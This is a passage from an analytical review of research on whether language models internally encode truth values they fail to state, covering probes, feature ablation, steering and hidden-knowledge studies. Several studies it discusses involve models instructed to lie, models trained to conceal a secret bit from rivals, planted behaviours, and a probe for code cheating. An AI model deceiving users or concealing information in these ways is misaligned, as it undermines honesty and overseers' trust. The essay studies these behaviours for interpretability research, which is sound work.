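- alignment with the probe: |w · dᵢ|
- effect on the answer: the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = score of "True" − score of "False"

The second quantity is how fast the margin M changes as feature i becomes slightly stronger. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100, and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of about 12% is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

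To test the features directly, the researchers removed a set S of them and let the model continue:

new activation = activation − sum of fᵢdᵢ over the features in S

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers when there were 16 of them and 27% when there were 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In every case the model still answered "True" or "False". A further comparison, repeated with five random seeds, used 16 features at a time:

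| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |
| Features with the largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |

Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1%, so the direction as a whole affects the model's behavior, and the finding concerns its components. Alignment is a poor guide to how much a feature contributes to the probe's score because it ignores how strongly the feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. The set in the last row, which accounts for strength, shared only 3 of its 16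 features with the most aligned set.

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe also flipped answers, about six times as many as removing random features did. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the groups narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

Flips rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 of the features high on both lists, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. Removing the last 30 partly canceled the effect of removing the others, because those 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Intervening on a large group of features can therefore appear to do little even when the model uses many of them.

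### From "True" to "False"

These flips did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Part of this imbalance has a simple cause, which is that the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements and so had few "False" answers to change. If half of the statements were true, the published totals imply roughly these counts:

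| | Answered "True" before | Answered "True" after |
|---|---|---|
| 400 true statements | 316 | 246 |
| 400 false statements | 394 | 382 |

By this estimate, the model had lied as instructed about nearly all the false statements but had still called most of the true ones true. Removing the features mainly made it lie about more of the true statements.

The researchers explain that the features supply evidence for "True", so removing them makes "False" more likely. That could mean the model encoded the statement's truth, and that this value had been counteracting the instruction to lie. But the features might also favor the word "True" whether or not the statement is true. Answers about true statements would then flip more often only because the model was less certain of them.

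The study covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. The method depends on the autoencoder preserving what the probe detects. When the researchers tried the method on Qwen3-8B with a probe for cheating in code, the autoencoder's features retained only 26% of the probe's score. Removing those features barely affected the original probe.

### A truth value for the next sentence

All these experiments change a truth value that the model has already encoded. They don't explain why a model would learn to compute one when nobody asks for a verdict. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to do this because the truth of one sentence helps to predict the next, if true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones.

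They demonstrated this with a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each training text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, for example "France", "Paris", "Churchill", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorized all the facts should then give the correct second attribute these probabilities:

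| | First pair correct | First pair wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores whether the first pair is correct | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Model that takes it into account | about 1 | 0.002 |

With a very large number of attributes, the average improvement in prediction is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Training rewards even small improvements of this kind.

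In the simplest version of the network, the computation works as follows:

1. The first subject retrieves its correct attribute from memory.
2. The attribute that actually appears in the text contributes the negative of itself. If the two match, they largely cancel. If they differ, both remain in the activation.
3. A normalization step divides the activation by its length, so anything left over from the first pair weakens the evidence about the second.

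For example, if the evidence for the second attribute has size 1 and nothing remains from the first pair, the evidence still has size 1 after normalization. If a leftover of size 2 remains at right angles to the evidence, the total length is √5, and normalization shrinks the evidence to about 0.45. The network therefore makes a confident prediction after a true pair and a less confident one after a false pair. A linear probe can separate true from false pairs after the normalization step but not before it.

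In a version where ρ was 0.99 and the network learned all its parameters, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on short factual sentences went through the same two stages.

This makes it useful for a model to encode a truth value that the current sentence doesn't need. The model can evaluate "The capital of France is Rome" only after the sentence is written. The truth value is then an intermediate value for the text that follows, though it would seem unused if researchers looked only at that sentence. It differs from Lewis's semantic values because it affects a separate sentence and no operator such as "will" acts on it. It is also as much about the text as about the sentence, because the text's reliability is what helps predict the rest. That might be one reason why decoded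 truth values change to fit the role-play when a conversation moves into one, though nobody has tested this.

The evidence from full-size models is suggestive. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer to a factual question a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the probability again by adding three times the difference of means at layer 11, but they added it to every token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier sentences' truth values.

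Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance predicts. But an event is labeled false if the article presents it as not having happened, so a true sentence such as "The talks did not take place" can contain an event labeled false.

### Driving, intermediate or idle

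The evidence that truth values drive outputs is strongest when the prompt asks for a true/false verdict, because several groups have changed such verdicts with different models and methods. They have been less successful at showing that the value they changed represented truth rather than probability or the planned answer. For intermediate values, the best evidence is still the experiment by Schouten and colleagues, in which changing a premise's value changed the decoded value of the conclusion. The toy transformer gives another reason to expect such values, but none of these experiments traces the effect of one truth value on another, and then on the answer, in a full-size model.

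The closest example of a value that is encoded but does not drive outputs comes from Jayabahu's experiments with allies and rivals. Two of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave rivals the same answer whether the secret bit was 0 or 1, instead of learning to lie about it. With allies, they reported the bit correctly every time. In the conversations with rivals, a probe on the final layer could still recover the bit perfectly at the token where the model produces its answer. So the bit did not determine what the models told rivals, though it may have shifted the scores slightly, and here too the probe may only have read a copy of the bit.

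Apart from Llama-2-70B, the language models in these interventions have at most about 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, logistic regression's direction for cities had stronger effects in the larger model (0.61 and 1.00) than in the 13-billion-parameter model (0.33 and 0.52). A direction that seems to have little effect in a small model may therefore control the answer in a larger one.

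## Does a model keep track of the prompt when it answers against it?

Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, then asks where Alice lives, and the model answers "Peru". Alice is invented, so "Alice lives in Laos" is true only relative to the prompt, and the model can't have learned it in training. Errors like this are the closest tested case of a context-relative truth that the answer doesn't express. The evidence is indirect, because in most experiments a probe recovers a word such as "Laos" rather than the truth value of a sentence.

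If a probe recovers "Laos" while the model answers "Peru", there are three possibilities:

- The value is idle, so changing it would leave every score unchanged.
- The value is outvoted. It raises the score of "Laos" from 1 to 2.5, say, but "Peru" has a score of 3.
- A competitor overrides it. Some other particular value, such as the country mentioned last, determines the answer in its place.

The last two can overlap, since a competitor may win by getting a higher score. Counting wrong answers can't distinguish a value that has no effect on the output from one whose effect is outweighed. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), copying the output of one attention layer from another run produced the predicted new answer in only 1 of 80 pairs, while copying the whole residual stream at that layer produced it in 29. Copying the attention output still raised the new answer's score relative to the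 alternatives, by about a seventh as much as copying the residual stream did, an effect that the count of new answers mostly misses.

### Binding words into statements

To answer the question about Alice, a model has to record which country goes with which name. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching vectors to the activations of a name and its attribute, which mark the two as belonging together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, a paper first released in 2024, used this to read whole statements from activations:

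1. Probes go through the tokens and detect names, countries, occupations and so on.
2. The method compares the activations of the detected words within a "binding subspace", a set of directions along which words that belong together are similar and other words are not.
3. If "Laos" is similar to "Alice" there and "Peru" is similar to "Bob", the output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

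The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, but they can only produce statements built from a fixed list of properties.

The researchers then tried three settings in which misleading text, behavior planted in training, or gender bias led models to give answers that were unfaithful to the prompt. The decoded statements remained faithful. Feng and colleagues take this to suggest that models often represent the prompt correctly and go wrong when they turn that representation into an answer.

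This is plausible, but the result is consistent with all three possibilities. The activations at "Alice" and "Laos" can't depend on later text, so if the misleading text follows the facts, they are the same whether or not the model goes on to answer correctly. Reading the activations at the token where the model gives its answer is more informative.

### Eight tasks and a question

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests this with lists. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words (for example, "pilot: measure"), continues with 64 random tokens, and ends with "The task for pilot is:". The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so the model could not know them from training. They counted the highest-scoring of 25 possible action words as the model's answer, and trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation to predict the correct word.

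The study tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, 14 of which made enough mistakes to measure. On the prompts a model got wrong, the probe named the correct task 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B, and two of the weakest models were below 12.5%.

A probe might do this by detecting the last task on the list. The researchers therefore kept each list the same and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight, and the actual probes were right about half the time. This control included prompts that the models answered correctly, so it is weaker evidence about the errors than about the probes.

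*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) applies the same kind of task to models saved at different stages of training. In Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs per list, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over training, while the model's accuracy reached only 61%. By the end, the probe was right on 95% of the prompts the model got wrong. Probe accuracy also rose in the Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but stayed near chance in two smaller ones.

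The probe improved more than the model's answers did, but it did not start to improve detectably earlier. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found a different pattern in the same family of models. An internal probe was almost perfect from the first checkpoint measured, while in the 2.8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC of a score taken from the output rose gradually from 0.53 to 0.97.

Fine-tuning can narrow the gap. After OLMo-2-7B's developers trained it on example responses, its errors on the list task fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 prompts, and probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%.

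### A right probe and a wrong answer

It is tempting to conclude that Pythia-1.4B has the right task in its activations and loses it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that this doesn't follow. Let

- Z be the right answer
- R be the last token's activation just before the model converts it into scores
- S be the scores of the possible answers
- Ẑ be the answer with the highest score

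The model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S. A computation can't add information about Z that its input lacked, a principle called the data-processing inequality. If H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know R, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Comparing a probe on R with the model's answer covers both steps, so the probe's whole advantage may come from the second, where the model discards everything about the scores except which is highest.

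In a simple case, the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R equals Z, and the two scores are 0 and Z − 2.

| Right answer | Score of "0" | Score of "1" | Model's answer | Probe on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The model always answers "0", so it is right half the time. The probe is right every time, including when the model is wrong. But the score of "1" is −2 when "0" is right and −1 when "1" is right, so the scores identify the right answer as well as R does. The three uncertainties are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Adding 1.5 to the score of "1" would make all the answers correct. The value isn't idle here, because it raises the score of "1" by one point when "1" is right, but that increase is too small to change the answer.

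The information that the scores actually lack is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such a loss by training one decoder on the activation and another on the scores, then comparing them on the prompts that Pythia-1.4B got wrong. They measured log loss, which is lower when a decoder gives the right answer a higher probability. They subtracted the activation decoder's log loss from the score decoder's, so a positive difference would favor the activation.

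| Training step | Wrong answers | Log loss from scores minus log loss from activation | 95% interval | Accuracy: activation / scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% / 2.6% |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0% / 18.1% |

At the end of training, the activation had no detectable advantage. This is weak evidence that nothing is lost, because neither decoder did clearly better than guessing at random among the six listed tasks (16.7%). The decoders had about 20 training examples per action word, and the test prompts used new wording. The researchers say that the comparison can't measure the true difference in information. Their main point rests on the counterexample, which doesn't depend on the experiment.

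The scores give mixed evidence of outvoting. The right task came second in 43 of the 193 late errors (22%), about what we would expect if the model ranked the five remaining tasks at random. In another set of 272 late errors, the probe was right in 225. The model gave the right task a probability of at least one in six in 78 of those 225 errors and a lower probability in the other 147. So some of the errors were near misses, but most weren't. Even when the right task has a low score, the scores as a whole may still contain the information.

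Outvoting is easier to see in a task where six models tracked a variable through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one far more often than chance. The recovered value was the model's second-highest-scoring answer in 29–41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the model's own scores in any of the six.

### A model that always says yes

Something very close to the two-answer example happens in a real model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change, such as an added "not" or two swapped roles. This test is closer to context-relative truth than a list of tasks is, because a valid conclusion has to be true if the premises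 are, whether or not anyone accepts the premises.

The model answered "yes" 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on forms of argument that were not in its training data.

The researchers then looked at the model's scores for its two possible answers:

margin = score of "yes" − score of "no"

The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above 0. The margin was above 0 for every prompt, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above 0. Yet it tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. When the researchers moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, a value they fitted on other forms of argument, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. The average margin fell almost to 0, the order of the prompts by margin stayed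 similar, and accuracy rose to 81.9%.

Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the scores, where a general bias toward "yes" outweighed it. The probe still did better than the margin by 0.076, though this gap shrank to about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues regard the remainder as concealed from the output, but their margin uses only two of the model's scores, so some of the remainder could be in the others. The probe also had an advantage because they fitted it, but not the margin, to labels. They didn't change any activations, so it is unclear whether the value that the probe reads in layer 18 is the one that affects the margin.

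The probe detects more than validity. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sound less plausible. The best evidence that validity also matters comes from conclusions with swapped roles, which use the same words as the valid ones. On these, a probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

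The same model also said "yes" to every question about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the probe's AUROC was only 0.58, so there was hardly any encoded truth value to override. Answering "yes" to every question can therefore have quite different explanations on different tasks.

Larger models judge validity much better. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was right 93.2% of the time in this test. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families scored between 81% and 91% without written reasoning. But models answer at chance level in some other tasks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports that models judging candidate answers to planning problems were right 50% of the time on average, while probes were right 66% of the time. This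 compares probes with the models' answers, so a bias like the one in Qwen3-0.6B could explain the gap.

### Steering toward the decoded task

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to correct the errors in their list task. When the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the last token's activation:

new activation = activation + 0.5 × (length of activation) × u

Here u is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for the task the model named to the average for the task the probe recovered. Steering with u raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. Random directions of the same length corrected only 2–18% of errors. However, the models kept only 64–97% of the answers that had been right before steering.

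So the later layers respond to this direction, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses the value the probe reads. The researchers used their own probe to identify the right task, then pushed the activation a long way toward it. This could work even if the model didn't use its own record of the task.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's results from different stages of training illustrate the problem. They compared steering toward the task that the probe recovered with steering toward the task that was actually right. These are the errors corrected in Pythia-1.4B:

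| Training step | Errors | Toward the right task | Toward the probe's task | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering already corrected 80% of the errors when the researchers supplied the right task, but only 19% when the probe supplied the task. Steering toward the probe's task may therefore have improved later because the probe identified the right task more often, but the saved results don't show how often it did.

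To test whether a model normally uses its record of the task, researchers could remove or replace that record and check whether the right task's score falls, including on prompts that the model gets wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues briefly mention the closest measurement to this. They estimated how much the output changes in response to a small change along the binding direction, and found that the output was no less sensitive on wrong answers than on right ones. If the model stores the task along that direction, this counts against the idea that the record has no effect on the output when the model answers wrongly. It seems more likely that the record does have an effect but something else outweighs it, though the researchers don't identify what.

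### When a more recent value wins

The competing answer is easier to identify in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. A harder version sets one key to several values in turn and asks for the first. Models often gave a more recent value instead.

The probe accuracy of 74% on wrong answers, mentioned earlier, comes from the easier task with Qwen2.5-3B and the shorter of two distances. Accuracy fell steeply with more filler:

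| Task | Filler tokens in each gap | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| One key, first value | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, first value | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

Chance is about 2%, so some information remained in every case. But the right value became much harder to decode over longer distances, which suggests that the model partly lost it rather than just failing to use it.

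The paper also proves that a model fails to use available information whenever a probe carries more information about the right value than the model's answer does. In this proof, information is "used" only if it is present in the chosen answer. By this definition, the model in the two-answer example above would use 0 of 1 bit, even though the value changes the scores. The definition can't distinguish a value that has no effect on the scores from one that affects them too little to change the answer. The probe in the table reads the last layer at the token where the model answers. Only the conversion into scores remains after that point, so a decoder trained on those scores might do as well as the probe.

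In three model families, researchers patched activations from prompts that the model answered correctly into prompts that it got wrong. Late attention blocks tended to restore the right value, while late feed-forward blocks tended to corrupt it. In Gemma, one of the three families, an attention head also counteracts the preference for recent values. These results fit better with a competing value overriding the right one than with the right one having no effect on the output.

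With gaps of 1,024 tokens, repeating the right pair every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The repetition puts a copy of the pair close to the question, so the improvement doesn't show what the model had been doing with the original.

### When the prompt contradicts common sense

A competing answer can also come from training. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models prompts that contradict common sense, such as one stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes/no questions about cause and effect. They trained a probe on prompts that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that don't. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe gave the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models gave it 35–52.5% of the time.

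The models scored around 50%. Ding and Zhang describe them as reverting to common sense, but a model that always did so would score close to 0%. The right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the prompts, so a model that always said "yes" would score 47.5%, as DeepSeek's model did, and one that always said "no" would score 52.5%, the top of the models' range. Ding and Zhang reject constant answering as an explanation because not every model's score matches it, but a strong bias toward one word could still explain much of the gap, as it does in Qwen3-0.6B.

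Their interventions don't settle whether the value affects the model's output. On 30 pairs of commonsense prompts, erasing one direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations removed 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for a question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped. Erasing a random direction removed under 1%. The direction therefore affects the output when the prompt agrees with common sense. Pushing activations along it changed the accuracy of yes/no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it could have shifted the output probabilities by too little to flip an answer.

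The researchers also replaced the last token's whole activation at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense prompt, which corrected 57% of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so the altered model may have just given the other prompt's answer.

The form of the question mattered much more. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99% of the time when it chose between two arrows labeled A and B. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model struggles to put the answer into words. But choosing an arrow may be an easier task. Even if smoking prevents lung cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, as common sense suggests.

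The probe may have benefited in the same way, since the researchers made its training pairs by swapping cause and effect. They acknowledge that its labels are partly confounded with the question's format. When they wrote stricter prompts that distinguish causing from merely occurring together, the probe was right every time on Qwen2.5-14B, but so were the model's yes/no answers. The probe and the model's answers therefore agreed on the prompts that best support the researchers' reading of the probe.

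### Facts that change

In all these prompts, a fact stays true once stated, whereas what is true in a story changes as the story goes on. When Ravulapalli and colleagues added a later instruction that replaced one of the listed tasks, probe accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers fell to about the level of picking a listed task at random. It also fell to about that level when a pair applied only within a stated part of the prompt.

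Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar limit with prompts that describe objects moving between boxes. Probes identified an object's original location 54–87% of the time and its current one only 0–29% of the time. The problem seems to persist in larger models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that, at the final token, even Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently encode the updated contents of all the boxes. The model might instead work out a box's contents only when asked about that box.

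A probe can therefore recover what a prompt said earlier without recovering what is true by the end of the prompt. If the prompt about Alice later said that she moved to Peru, a probe that still output "Laos" would have found a record of the earlier sentence, and the answer "Peru" would be correct.

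## Do models encode facts that they fail to state?

A model can also give a wrong answer about the actual world even though it may have learned the right one in training. When researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that models encode more facts than they state, which it calls hidden knowledge. The argument is about truth in the actual world, so it bears only indirectly on truth within a story or under given premises.

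### Knowledge as a ranking

One wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned, because the model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect many possible answers to a question, score each of them, and compute

K = (pairs where the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

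A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model outputs, and internal if it also uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method reaches a clearly higher average K than every external method. These are some of the scores for the Volvo question:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" when shown the answer | Probe |
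|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last. When the model judges each answer in turn, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, while "Volvo" scores higher than two. Only the probe, a logistic regression on the activation for the question and answer together, scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

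However, K measures a ranking rather than truth values. The probe gave neither right answer a probability above 0.5, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would have labeled all six answers false.

### Right answers that never came up

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on questions that shared no names with the test questions, so it couldn't learn the facts from its own training.

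The probe had a higher K than all three external methods for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method (as 0.70 is 40% higher than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

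The 9% is about a sixth of the questions that the model always got wrong. How surprising this is depends on how many different wrong answers each question had. A random ranking would also put the right answer first about a sixth of the time if there were five wrong answers, but only about 2% of the time if there were fifty.

Using the probe to select answers improved accuracy modestly. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, selecting by probe score would have achieved 32.0%.

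### How much reaches the output scores?

Hidden knowledge looks largest when researchers compare activations only with what a model writes. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model, trained on activations and a few dozen labeled examples, often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, better than the model's text did. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the linear model had labeled examples, and the written answer contains much less information than the output scores that produced it.

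*What do your logits know?* measures how much less. The researchers showed vision-language models pictures of simple shapes and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", to be answered in one word. They then trained probes to recover other details of the picture, either from activations or from the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. These are results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

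| Detail | No information | Activations (best layer) | Top 2 scores | Top 30–40 scores | Top 500–600 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the object asked about (accuracy) | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Size of that object (accuracy) | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 87% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

The top two output scores, for "Yes" and "No", contain little information about these details, but several hundred scores contain nearly as much as the activations do. The size of the object could be recovered even when the question hadn't mentioned it. So information missing from a model's answer may still be present in its output scores, as with the errors about the prompt in the previous section.

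Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every external method, which would include a classifier trained on the output scores. They tested only three external methods and trained none of them, so the true gap could be smaller than 40%. It could also be larger, since a better internal method might beat their probe.

### A baseline that hides the options

The size of the gap also depends on which external method researchers choose. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions, then used that direction to choose answers to other multiple-choice questions. On five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this was more accurate than using the models' own probabilities, by up to 32 percentage points on science and general knowledge. The margin was 38 to 52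 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These margins depend on a weak baseline, so they are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they appear.

The baseline gave the model each question without the options and scored each answer by the probability of its words, adjusted for length. A right answer can score lower than a wrong one on this measure just because it is oddly phrased, and the model cannot compare the options. A stricter test would include all the options in the prompt and have the model pick one.

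Two other results in the paper are reasons for caution. A direction from science questions raised three models' accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction from TruthfulQA itself. The larger gain may come partly from how the correct answers in TruthfulQA are worded. When a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for its default answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%.

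Gekhman and colleagues' results are harder to explain away like this because they did ask the models to judge each answer. Asking for these judgments was the best external method in every test and the main reason the gap in Llama was small. But they didn't show the models all the candidates at once either, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

### Probes that read confidence

A probe may also seem to detect hidden knowledge when it only detects the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability the model gives to any token. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

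To see what a probe adds, one can compute a partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that confidence explains. If P is the probe's score, L the loss and U the model's lack of confidence, the formula for a single control is

r(P, L given U) = (r_PL − r_PU · r_LU) / √((1 − r_PU²)(1 − r_LU²))

Suppose the probe and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with lack of confidence. The partial correlation between the probe and the loss, controlling for confidence, is then (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the probe's apparent success.

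In GPT-2, controlling for confidence and the length of the activation reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. When Carmichael also controlled for how spread out the model's output probabilities were, the correlation fell to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

In some models, the rest is more than rescaled confidence, since a probe on the middle layers still helped after Carmichael controlled for a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer. In others, including Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, almost nothing remained. Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had this information early in training and then lost it, even as their predictions improved. Where the signal survived, it helped detect errors in question answering. A probe that flagged 20% of answers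 caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence missed.

Loss is a poor measure of truth because a true sentence can contain an unexpected word, and Carmichael says the results don't concern truth. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) is more relevant because it predicts whether answers are wrong. Adding activations to a predictor that already used the outputs raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. The gains were 0.002 and 0.004 on questions about whether an identifier exists, where the predictor was already almost perfect without activations. All four gains were statistically significant.

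### Could another model's activations do as well?

Some questions are harder than others for almost any model, so a probe might predict errors by detecting hard questions, without any information about what this particular model has learned. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, once from its own activations for that question and once from another model's.

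On the full sets of questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage. For factual questions, only one of the three models' probes did better than probes on another model, and for mathematics none did. But two models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one will succeed is usually a sign that the other will too.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, probes of the model's own activations now beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect one. On mathematics, the model's own activations still gave no advantage. Qwen3-32B followed the same pattern on two of the three factual datasets.

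This is weak evidence that activations contain something specific to a model's own knowledge. The published figures for trivia questions imply that, at the best layer, the three models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59. The test also favors a model's own probe, because on these questions any sign in the other model's activations that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction and lowers the outside probe's score.

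Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in a factual question alone accounted for much of a probe's success. These probes may therefore mostly detect familiarity with the subject. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Compared with the best predictor based on features of the prompt, activations improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall and made them 2.5 points worse on obscure topics, but both differences were within the noise. The paper points out that a model has to encode whether it will refuse to answer, because the model itself determines that, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

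### Recall or truth?

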